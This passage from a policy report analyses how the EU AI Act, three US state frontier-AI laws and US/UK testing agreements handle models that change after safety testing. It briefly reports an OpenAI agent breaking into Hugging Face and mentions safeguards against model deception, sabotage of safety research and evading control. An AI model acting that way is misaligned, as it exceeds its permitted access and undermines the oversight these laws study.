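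Whether the June tools and the July budget undermine the original assessment depends largely on what the developer was planning in January. If it already intended to add a web browser, code execution and longer reasoning, the January tests should have included them, and the assessment may be unaffected. If it planned them later, the assessment has a gap, which the developer must fill before release if it considers the change material. Pacchiardi and colleagues would not count either the tools or the budget as a change to the model, because neither changes the weights. The Code is better suited to safety here because it lists both.

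If a developer adds an instruction to be brief to the system prompt, the Model Report becomes out of date because it contains the old prompt. The change probably does not undermine the safety case, so the developer can wait until the next scheduled update to correct the report. Quantisation also does not require an earlier update under Measure 7.6, unless the developer has reason to think that it weakened the safeguards.

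The EU's systemic risk rules may not cover the smaller model used in the August routing. If it comes from the same pre-training run as the larger model, it is another version of that model, and the Model Report must describe it. If it comes from a separate run and stays below the threshold for systemic risk, Article 55 and the Code's safety chapter do not apply to it. In that case, a tenth of the requests go to a model that may never have had a systemic risk assessment, under the name of one that did. The developer must still document the smaller model under Article 53, and should mention the routing when describing how the larger model fits into the product.

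The six-monthly report is due by 1 September. The developer cannot use the exception for unchanged models, because it has at least added tools. It should then give the AI Office an account of the changes that affect the risks, unless the model still counts as similarly safe or a more capable one is less than a month away. That may be almost five months after the first of these changes reached users. Neither the Act nor the Code requires the developer to announce the changes publicly as they happen or to take down the link to the January results, but it may have to publish a summary of the updated report if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

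## EU rules for high-risk AI systems

The AI Act regulates AI systems separately from the models inside them. A *system* is the finished product, such as a program that ranks job applicants. It usually combines a model with instructions, other software and an interface. The strictest rules cover *high-risk* systems. Some are products, or safety components of products, that already need an outside check under EU safety law, as many medical devices do. Others are high-risk because of their purpose, and Annex III lists these purposes in eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. The European Commission's online guide *AI Act* gives CV-sorting software and AI in robot-assisted surgery as examples of high-risk systems.

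Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must put it through a *conformity assessment*, the process of demonstrating that the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on risk management, training data, human oversight and accuracy. The assessment provides a documented baseline for comparing later versions. These duties are not yet compulsory. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the purposes in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

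### When a change is substantial

A provider may change a high-risk system after the conformity assessment, but a *substantial modification* requires a new assessment. Article 3(23) defines this as a change made after the system went on the market or into service that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. The 2026 amendments did not change this definition, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

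Article 3(23) covers changes that do affect compliance, whereas Recital 128 also covers any change that "may affect" it, such as a new operating system or software architecture. A provider that has replaced a model and not yet tested the new one already needs a new assessment under the recital, but under the article it could wait to see whether compliance has changed. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but recitals cannot override its articles.

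*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) lists changes that could count as substantial, including fine-tuning or distilling the model, adding tools, rewriting a system prompt in a way that unlocks new abilities, reconfiguring filters and altering how people supervise the system. The paper also draws on the Blue Guide, the Commission's general guidance on product law, under which a change is substantial when it takes a product outside its original risk assessment and creates a new hazard or raises the risk. The provider then needs a full new assessment but doesn't have to repeat tests on aspects the change didn't affect.

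A change of purpose can be substantial even if the model stays the same. In one of Schnurr's examples, a retailer buys a tool that a vendor assessed for ranking outside applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer uses it to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance and performance records, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. These changes are probably a substantial modification. If so, the retailer becomes the provider because it made them, and must carry out the new assessment. Schnurr finds other changes harder to classify, such as using the tool for every job the retailer advertises, retraining it on the latest twelve months of applications, or adjusting the scoring through the vendor's settings page. The Commission plans guidelines on substantial modification, according to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*.

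### Changes planned in advance

Because the definition excludes foreseen and planned changes, a provider can avoid many new assessments by describing future updates in the first one. Article 43(4), which myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4* reproduces, applies this to systems that continue to learn after sale. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and included them in the technical documentation. Annex IV requires a detailed description of these changes and of the technical means of keeping the system compliant. *Recital 128* adds that the provider must also have assessed the changes. Makers of medical devices in the United States can get a similar plan authorised in advance.

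Suppose a vendor retrains its hiring tool every month and tests each version on the same 400 old applications, 200 from women and 200 from equally qualified men. In its documentation, the vendor promises to keep the two groups' shortlisting rates within 5 percentage points of each other. The version it assessed shortlists 50 women (25%) and 54 men (27%). An update that shortlists 48 women (24%) and 56 men (28%) is within the plan and needs no new assessment, even if every weight has changed. An update that shortlists 40 women (20%) and 60 men (30%) is outside the plan. It is probably also a substantial modification, even if the tool's overall accuracy improved, because the Act requires providers to detect and correct bias.

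The vendor has in effect written its own standard of behavioural equivalence, which covers only what the vendor chose to measure. If the documentation sets no limit for older applicants, the tool could start rejecting more of them and still comply with the plan. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique for calculating in advance how far fine-tuning will change a model's behaviour, and doubt that one will appear soon. This is a serious objection to a plan that only predicts the effects of updates, but a weaker one to a plan that commits the provider to testing each update and holding back those that fail.

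Schnurr points out that providers can choose strategically how broad to make the initial assessment. A vendor's statement that it will replace the underlying model from time to time should not be enough to treat every replacement as foreseen, because nobody can assess a model that does not exist yet. A vendor could more plausibly have its acceptance procedure assessed, including the tests and limits that any replacement must meet. A series of small updates may also add up to a different product, even if each one is insubstantial. Schnurr suggests that the AI Office consider a periodic check for this, but concedes that it would add to providers' costs.

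A provider may also want to try an update on some of its users first. Schnurr notes that this could count either as research on the new version or as deployment of a modified system. The Act's research exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act allows such tests for high-risk systems under rules that include a written plan, registration and the consent of the people involved.

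A planned change to one AI system can affect another that nobody has altered. Schnurr imagines a hospital where one program estimates the risk of an operation and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The first vendor recalibrates its program as planned, making it more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm program may now perform worse, because its vendor validated it with the old risk scores. Checking the alarm program's hash would not reveal the problem, because the program is still the one that passed its assessment.

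### Who decides whether to reassess

For most of the purposes in Annex III, including hiring, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, a procedure the Act calls *internal control*. The provider also decides whether it had foreseen a change and whether the change affects compliance, and no outside body has to agree with its conclusions.

Biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces at a distance or infer emotions, are the only Annex III systems that may currently need an outside assessment. Their providers can choose internal control instead only if they have fully applied *harmonised standards* (technical standards that the EU has officially recognised) or similar specifications from the Commission. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one harmonised standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, had appeared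 by then. If the rest are not ready by December 2027 and the Commission has not issued specifications instead, these providers will have to undergo the outside assessment in Annex VII.

Under Annex VII, an independent organisation that the authorities have approved to certify products (a *notified body*) examines the provider's quality management and the system's technical documentation. If satisfied, it issues a certificate. The provider must then tell the notified body before making any change that could affect the system's compliance or intended purpose, and must report any such change it discovers afterwards. The notified body assesses the change and decides whether it requires a new conformity assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. It also carries out periodic audits, during which it may test the system again.

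This is the closest the AI Act comes to requiring providers to serve the same model that was tested. The provider may offer the certified version but needs the notified body's approval for any change that could affect compliance. The provider still makes the first judgement about whether a change could affect compliance and must be reported. The certificate is also based on documents and tests, and Annex VII does not require the notified body to keep a copy or a hash of the weights.

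AI in regulated products follows the assessment procedure in the law for that product. The European Parliament and Council rewrote this rule in Article 43 in 2026, adding Annex VII's provisions on quality management and audits but not its provision on changes to a certified system. Whether the maker of a medical device must tell its notified body about a new version of the software therefore depends mainly on medical-device law. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification in any case.

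These rules are stricter than those for general-purpose models in some respects. Providers of general-purpose models must finish reassessing before they release a material change only under a voluntary code, whereas the Act itself requires every provider of a high-risk system to reassess it if it is substantially modified. The provider must also document the version it assessed and describe relevant changes over the system's life, which gives a firmer basis for comparing the current system with the assessed one. For a hiring tool, though, the vendor may carry out both the original assessment and the reassessment itself.

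### A hiring tool whose model changes

In a hypothetical case, a vendor assesses its hiring tool in January 2028. The tool sends each CV to a general-purpose model run by another company, the supplier, and an employer uses the resulting rankings. In June, the supplier replaces the model with a newer one under the same name.

The supplier knows about the change, but the Act doesn't expressly require it to tell the vendor about each update. Schnurr finds that the Act has few rules on how companies in the supply chain should notify each other. The vendor's best tool is Article 25(4), which requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access the vendor needs to comply. The 2026 amendments added AI models to the supplied parts the provision lists and made breaches punishable by fines. A well-advised vendor would demand notice before every update and time to test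 it. Some suppliers forbid customers to turn their products into high-risk systems. Schnurr considers it unclear whether these suppliers must still cooperate under Article 25(4) if a customer does so anyway.

If the vendor isn't told that the model has changed, it has to detect the change through the monitoring that the Act requires of providers after sale. The employer must also monitor the tool and report problems to the vendor, but it sees only its own applicants. If fewer women start to appear on its shortlists, the model may have changed, or different people may have applied.

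The vendor is responsible for any reassessment. It should run its fixed set of applications through the new model and compare the results with January's. If its documentation allowed for model replacements and the results are within the stated limits, it can record the update and needs no new assessment. If the replacement was unplanned and affects the tool's accuracy or its treatment of different groups, the vendor must carry out a new assessment. By then employers are using what is legally a new and unassessed system, so the vendor would have to go back to the old model, if the supplier still offers it, or suspend the tool until the assessment is finished.

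If a supplier replaces the model inside a vendor's hiring tool, a court would probably leave the duty with the vendor, although the Act, read literally, might make the supplier responsible. Any third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, and replacing the model modifies the hiring tool. But the supplier may have thousands of customers and not know that one of them sells hiring software, and Article 25(4) treats a company in this position as a supplier of parts.

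Only the supplier can readily prove that the weights changed, because it holds both sets of weights and the records of which one was running. The vendor can show that the same 400 applications now produce different rankings. If the difference exceeds the normal variation between runs, this is good evidence that the behaviour changed, but a new system prompt or a routing program could have the same effect. The tool must automatically log events, including those that help to identify a substantial modification, but the logs may identify the model only by its name, which stayed the same. A rejected applicant has even less evidence than the vendor.

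Supervision is also divided between a national authority, which oversees the hiring tool, and the AI Office, which oversees the supplier's model. If the authority cannot get the information it needs about the model, it can ask the AI Office to obtain it. If one company had developed both the model and the tool, the AI Office would generally supervise both.

The developer in the running example would fall under these rules if it sold a hiring tool based on its own model. Its five changes happen in 2027, before the duties begin, so none would require a new assessment. If everything happened a year later, any of the five might. Post-training, quantisation and a larger reasoning budget can change how the tool ranks people. A web browser would let the tool look up applicants online, and an instruction to be brief could remove the explanations that a human reviewer relies on. Routing a tenth of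 applications to a smaller model also changes the system, wherever that model came from, so the smaller model would need assessment here even though it might not under the systemic risk rules. The developer could still avoid a new assessment if it had planned and assessed the changes in January.

### What applies until December 2027

The high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. European Parliament Research reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the standards providers were supposed to rely on. The amending regulation, which set new dates for the duties, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original date. The new dates are fixed, so they will not move automatically if the standards are late again.

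Until December 2027, the AI Act does not require the vendor of a hiring tool to carry out a conformity assessment, or to reassess the tool when the model changes. Other laws still apply, including those on discrimination and data protection. The Act's ban on emotion recognition in workplaces has been in force since February 2025, and its duties for general-purpose models already apply to the model's supplier. Makers of medical devices must still follow medical-device law, including its rules on software changes.

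Many systems will remain exempt after the deadlines. Under the amended Article 111(2), a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date comes under these rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A single sale before that date exempts all later units of the same type and model, as long as the design stays the same. Critics cited by humanxai (2026) see this as an incentive to launch products before December 2027. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

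The exemption also gives vendors a reason not to improve old products. A tool first sold in November 2027 could stay outside the rules indefinitely if the vendor makes no significant changes to its design. If the supplier withdraws the tool's model in 2029, the vendor has to install another and may lose the exemption. The Act's recitals treat a significant design change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. But whether a change is a substantial modification depends on what the provider foresaw in its initial conformity assessment, and a tool that was exempt from the start may never have had one.

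## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

Congress has not passed a counterpart to the AI Act, so the rules for the most capable models in the United States come from three states. California's governor signed the first of these laws, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (Senate Bill 53, or SB 53), in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027, unless Congress or a court sets them aside first.

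None of the three laws requires a developer to serve the same model that was tested. All three require a developer to publish a report when it releases a new model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. None of them defines "substantially modified", so it is unclear how much a model can change before the developer must publish a new report. The laws also forbid misleading statements about the most serious risks.

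### Who SB 53 covers

SB 53 applies to developers of *frontier models*. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute in a database of AI policy documents, defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. That total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. A developer is a *large frontier developer* if it and its affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties relevant here apply only to large frontier developers.

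SB 53's computing threshold is ten times the one at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The model in the running example, trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, therefore falls under the EU's strictest rules for general-purpose models but not under SB 53.

Later training counts toward the compute threshold, so an update can bring a model under the law. A model whose original run took 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations is just below the threshold. Post-training with 2% of that amount raises the total to about 1.01 × 10²⁶, which makes it a frontier model.

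### The transparency report

A developer must publish a *transparency report* on its website before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. A smaller developer has to give only seven basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, none of which concerns testing.

A large developer must also summarise its assessments of *catastrophic risk*, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its safety framework. Catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human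 oversight, or evading control. A developer can include all this information in a system card.

Under SB 53, giving someone a model mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment. The developer in the running example therefore does not have to publish a report when it hands over its checkpoint in January, but it must publish one by the release on 1 March. The report does not have to identify the checkpoint that the evaluators tested. It must summarise assessments of risks "from the frontier model", which presumably means the model as released. A developer that had assessed only a very different early checkpoint might not comply. It could argue that the checkpoint and the released version are stages of one model, and the law has no rule for deciding when a checkpoint becomes a different model.

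SB 53's duty is weaker than Measure 7.6 of the EU's Code of Practice, which requires a full risk assessment before a material change reaches users. SB 53 requires a summary of the assessments that the developer's own framework requires. If the framework doesn't require a new assessment after an update, the report on the updated model may have little new to summarise. The state also does not review the report before release.

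### What "substantially modified" could mean

SB 53 requires a large developer to explain in its published framework how it "determines when its frontier models are substantially modified enough to require disclosures", but does not define "substantially modified". A developer could read this as letting each company choose its own criterion and comply by publishing and following it. A framework could then count only a new pre-training run as a substantial modification, and updates made without one would escape the reporting duty.

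There are good reasons to doubt this reading. Smaller frontier developers must also report on substantially modified models, but they need not have a framework. For them the phrase must have a meaning that doesn't depend on one, and it would be odd if it meant something else for large developers. Describing how a decision is made also does not make the developer's decision final. SB 53 requires courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes. A court could therefore reject a company's criterion as too lax, though it would probably give some weight to a reasonable one that the company had published in advance.

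SB 53 also leaves unclear whether the phrase covers changes outside the weights. It defines a frontier model by its training, and the modifications it names, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, both alter weights. This suggests that adding a web browser does not modify the model. But the statute's general definition of an AI model, "an engineered or machine-based system" that works out from its input how to produce outputs, could include the surrounding software. A wider reading also fits the report's purpose, because new tools or longer reasoning can make its risk summary outdated.

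An older Californian law on training data complicates this argument because it applies when a developer substantially modifies a generative AI "system or service". The Legislature evidently could have referred to a whole product in SB 53 too, but it chose "frontier model". A cautious developer would publish a new report whenever a change makes the old risk summary wrong, but it is unclear whether SB 53 requires this.

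No Californian agency can decide by regulation what counts as a substantial modification. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* reports that earlier drafts of the bill would have let the Attorney General update some definitions. Under the final law, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the Legislature. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027 and must address three definitions concerning frontier models and their developers, but need not address substantial modification.

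### No state test, and no tested version to match

SB 53 does not require any state body to test a model, so there is no officially tested version for the served model to match. Developers do the testing or hire others to do it. A large developer must describe its approach to using outside evaluators, but the statute sets no minimum for their involvement, and a developer could apparently comply by reporting that no outsiders took part.

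Earlier proposals would have required outside audits, though of companies' procedures and not of the models themselves. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required annual third-party audits, according to the law firm ZwillGen. A California State Assembly analysis says a draft of SB 53 required yearly audits, beginning in 2030, of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, but the final law does not require any audits.

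Federal testing could reduce what Californians learn about AI models. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If a testing agreement with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) required a developer to keep details of the tested version secret, the developer could argue that the agreement overrides its duty to publish them.

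### Binding promises and misleading statements

A developer can still be legally required to serve the tested model if it promises to do so. SB 53 requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. If a company promised in its framework to release only the checkpoint that evaluators had tested, SB 53 would in effect make that promise a legal duty. If it promised to repeat the evaluations after every round of post-training, it would have a much clearer duty regarding model changes than the one in the statute.

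Companies can weaken their obligations by promising less. They can also withdraw a promise, as long as they publish any material change to the framework, with a justification, within 30 days. A literal reading would let a company drop a retesting promise on 1 April, release an untested update on 5 April and publish the new framework on 1 May. The Attorney General could argue that the published framework binds the company until it publishes another. This reading is more sensible, because a secret amendment would defeat the purpose of publication, but the text is ambiguous.

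Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. Both bans exempt statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

A company would probably breach the ban if it claimed that its current model had passed a biological weapons test when only an earlier version had. Leaving old results online is a harder case, because they were accurate when the company published them. The Attorney General would have to argue that a link from the current product's page is a continuing statement about that product. The results would also have to concern catastrophic risk, so the ban could cover an outdated score for finding software flaws but not one for writing poetry, however misleading.

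### How California would find out

Only California's Attorney General can sue for civil penalties, which depend on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation, according to the full text in GovBuddy's *SB 53*. The maximum was cut from $10 million while the bill was being amended, according to a California Legislature analysis. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller developer that published a false report would violate SB 53 but could not be fined under it.

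SB 53 gives no official a routine right to inspect a developer's weights, servers or records. The Attorney General could demand evidence in a lawsuit but would first need a reason to bring one. Developers must keep, for five years, the unredacted versions of the documents they publish. They don't have to keep the weights they tested or a log of the versions they served, so the evidence needed to compare the tested and served models might no longer exist.

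Incident reports are unlikely to reveal a change of version, because serving an untested model is not in itself a *critical safety incident*. Tampering with weights counts as one only if it was unauthorised and someone was hurt or killed. A developer must report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Office also receives confidential summaries of the risks from a developer's internal use of its models, normally every three months, but no such updates on the versions that the public uses.

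Whistleblowers are therefore the most likely source of evidence. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can go to the Attorney General or a federal authority if they have reasonable cause to believe their employer has broken the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Protected employees can sue over retaliation, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Once an employee shows that the disclosure contributed to the employer's action, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

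SB 53's whistleblower protections may not cover an engineer who quantises a model or rewrites the routing program, even though that engineer may know more about the served version than the risk team does. SB 53 does preserve the engineer's right to report violations under California's general whistleblower law. Outside evaluators could notice that the public model behaves differently from the one they tested, but they have less protection because they are not the developer's employees and the Legislature removed contractors from SB 53's protections before passing the bill.

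### Complaints against OpenAI in 2026

In February 2026 the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the dispute concerned OpenAI's safety framework. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had said the model was its first to reach the framework's "high" risk category for cybersecurity. The framework requires safeguards against deception, sabotage of safety research and hidden capabilities for models in that category. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

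OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance". It said the extra safeguards were necessary only for a model that also had long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for extended periods), which GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown in testing. The company admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model.

The critics rejected both parts of this defence. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not be sure the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had led benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on proxies. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no penalty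 appears to have become public since.

Nobody alleged that OpenAI had assessed one version and served another. But a dispute over "substantially modified" could easily take the same course, with a company writing the criterion, releasing the model and then explaining what the criterion meant. The phrase matters most when a company changes a model and keeps the name. It made no difference here whether GPT-5.3-Codex was a new model or a modified one, because it had a new name and OpenAI published the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) at launch.

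Officials have also relied on more general laws. Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) reported that California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, was building an AI accountability programme while investigating sexualised images generated by xAI's chatbot. After an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face in July, the attorneys general of fifteen other states told OpenAI to preserve its records on the unreleased model involved and on its safety evaluations. Their letter (Iowa Attorney General, 2026) cited consumer protection and privacy laws and warned of court sanctions if evidence disappeared. None of the three states with frontier AI laws signed it. Such a demand can preserve evidence about a tested model, but this one came only after the incident was public.

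### New York's regulator

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally differed more from California's SB 53. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the act first applied only to models whose computing had cost more than $100 million. Amendments that the governor signed in March 2026 replaced much of the text with California's. The New York State Senate's version of the amended act has the same thresholds as SB 53, requires a transparency report in the same circumstances, and also leaves "substantially modified" undefined.

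The main difference is that New York created a regulator that could define "substantially modified". A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can adopt rules to implement the act "as needed". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) contrasts this with California, where the responsible agency has no such broad power, and notes the department's long record in cybersecurity regulation. The office could, for example, treat a model as substantially modified if its score on a named test of dangerous capabilities rises by more than a stated margin. The act also lets the office consider further reporting requirements to help safety and transparency, which might include a record of version changes. Developers would probably challenge a rule that went much beyond the statute.

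New York also requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle the matters their frameworks cover, including how they identify a substantial modification. California requires only a description of their approach, so a single vague sentence might meet California's requirement but not New York's. However, the amended RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections of its own and does not require an audit.

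### Illinois's auditors

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, adopted on 6 July 2026, also copies California's wording on modified models, but it adds two provisions that could help with verification. One requires large developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". The act does not require these summaries to include a hash or any other version identifier, so software can read the claims but cannot match them to specific weights.

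The annual independent audit is more promising. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying if that is later, a large developer must hire an outside auditor to check whether it has met the act's requirements on frameworks, transparency reports and truthful statements. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the findings. The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents, though the developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises without taking copies.

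To check whether every substantially modified version had its own report, an auditor would need to know which versions the developer had served. That could justify a request for deployment logs and hashes, but the act does not require a developer to create such records or an auditor to test a model. An auditor could also accept the developer's criterion for a substantial modification and check only that the developer applied it consistently.

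The public and the state receive a redacted copy of the auditor's report. The developer must keep the full report while the model is deployed and for five years afterward. The three laws require no other record to be kept that long, but this duty covers the auditor's findings, not the tested weights. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) lists maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, including failure to have the audit done.

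| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 2028 |
| Regulator with express power to define "substantially modified" by rule | None | Office in the Department of Financial Services | None |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Records to keep | Unredacted documents, five years | Unredacted documents, five years | The same, plus the audit report for the model's life and five years |
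| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Body that receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | State emergency agency and Attorney General |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Its own whistleblower protections | Yes | No | Yes |

### The five changes under state law

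The model in the running example is too small for the state laws to apply. In this section's version, the original training took 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and the developer has revenue above $500 million and offers the model in all three states. The developer published a transparency report when it released the model on 1 March 2027. Whether it must publish another depends on how a court reads "substantially modified".

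| Change in 2027 | If only the weights count | If the whole system counts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 April: post-training | New report, if the training is substantial | New report, if the training is substantial |
| 3 May: quantisation | Probably no report | Probably no report, unless safeguards suffer |
| 1 June: system prompt and tools | No report | Report likely for the tools |
| 1 July: computing budget | No report | Report if longer reasoning raises the risk |
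| 2 August: routing to a smaller model | No report on the larger model | Unclear |

The April training is the most likely to require a report, because improving a model's programming skills can also make it better at cyberattacks, which are among the catastrophic risks. State law sets no minimum amount of computing for a modification, so the April training is not exempt just because it was small. Quantisation changes nearly every weight, but a court would be unlikely to call this change substantial if the model still behaved the same way.

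The smaller model in August may not be a frontier model. If its own training took less than 10²⁶ operations, the developer can send it a tenth of the traffic without publishing anything about its risks. If the developer made it by cutting down the larger model, the larger model's training might count toward its total, because the statutes count material modifications to an earlier model. However, they don't mention this technique.

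The developer may also have written a criterion that excludes all five changes. If its framework promises a new report whenever it renames a model, it never has to publish one, because the name stays the same. California could challenge this criterion in court, and New York could replace it with a rule. In Illinois, an auditor could criticise it from 2028, although the act doesn't specify whether the first audit must cover changes made in 2027.

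If a court decided that each of the five changes required a report and counted each missing report as a separate violation, California could impose up to $5 million. New York and Illinois could each impose up to $13 million, with $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each of the other four. The total of $31 million is about 0.16% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year, compared with the EU's maximum of 3%.

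The page's link to the January results is a separate problem. If those results cover dangerous capabilities, each change that makes the model riskier also makes the page more misleading. By August, the developer would find it hard to argue that leaving the page unchanged was reasonable. The three states' laws therefore give officials some basis for acting against the outdated page.

### Whether disclosure is enough

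Supporters of these laws argue that legislators cannot write good technical rules for models that change quickly. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report by the American Enterprise Institute think tank, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for this reason. The argument applies well to changed models, because a statute that listed every update requiring a new test would soon omit something important. Under SB 53, a developer can repair a broken safeguard immediately and, if the change is substantial, publish the report at the same time.

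*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, argues that policymakers who act early may entrench bad rules, while those who wait may leave the public exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose their reasons for them, and public bodies gain the means to check the companies' claims. New York and Illinois adopted similar laws, which suggests that other governments find the approach workable.

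SB 53 relies much more on trusting companies than on verifying what they do. The Attorney General can sue and employees can come forward, but no public body can routinely check which model a company is running. Ziosi and the other writers accept that SB 53 is only a first step and want California to strengthen independent evaluation and obtain enough information about serious incidents. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, is harsher, telling Nolan that the law asks companies to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", follow it and be honest about it.

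Johnston's description is fair, and it points to a bad incentive. A company that promises to retest after every update risks a penalty if it breaks that promise, while a competitor with a vaguer framework avoids that risk. Publishing frameworks partly offsets this, because customers and journalists can compare them and criticise the vague ones. The Midas Project could bring its complaint only because OpenAI had published both its framework and its account of the model.

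But that complaint concerned a launch, which everyone could see. When the developer in the running example quantises its model on 3 May, the model's name stays the same and outsiders have no document to compare with the framework. Disclosure laws work much less well for such changes because the public does not know there is anything to disclose. New York's office could try to address this by requiring a short notice whenever a developer changes a frontier model's weights, tools, computing budget or routing. Illinois's auditors could then compare the notices with the developer's server records. A notice need not involve a new safety test, so developers would keep most of the flexibility that supporters of the present laws value.

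## Testing agreements with the US and UK government institutes

The three state laws leave testing to the developers, but two public bodies also test leading American models, often before release. The American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The British one is the AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government set up after the first AI safety summit in 2023. Both depend on developers agreeing to hand over their models. The American announcements mention no obligation to serve the tested version or to tell CAISI when it changes, and AISI has no legal power to require either.

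### Agreements with five American companies

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, signed separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to "major new models" before and after public release. It would also do joint research with the companies and suggest safety improvements, in collaboration with its British counterpart. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, reports that the memoranda are not legally binding. Even if one contained a promise to serve the tested version, a court would probably not enforce that promise.

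On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST said it had also renegotiated the earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* identifies the earlier partnerships as those with OpenAI and Anthropic. The announcement doesn't list the terms that changed.

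| Subject | 2024 announcement: OpenAI and Anthropic | 2026 announcement: Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access before release | Yes, to "major new models" | Yes |
| Access after release | Yes | Yes |
| Versions with fewer safeguards | Not mentioned | Developers frequently provide them |
| Testing in classified settings | Not mentioned | Possible under the agreements |
| Serving the version that CAISI tested | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
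| Notice when a served model changes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The agreements may contain terms that the announcements don't mention. CAISI's evaluators need a way to refer to what they tested, so a developer presumably names the checkpoint it hands over, and a clause requiring notice of later changes would be easy to add. But NIST emphasises that it drafted the 2026 agreements with the flexibility to respond quickly to advances in AI, which suggests general wording. The phrase "major new models" in the 2024 announcement also suggests this. A developer that retrains or compresses a model but keeps its name could reasonably say that it has no major new model to offer.

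Access after release is the most useful of the known terms because it lets CAISI test the model the public is using. But CAISI has to know when to retest. It could retest every model every month, which would be expensive, or wait until a developer or user reports a change.

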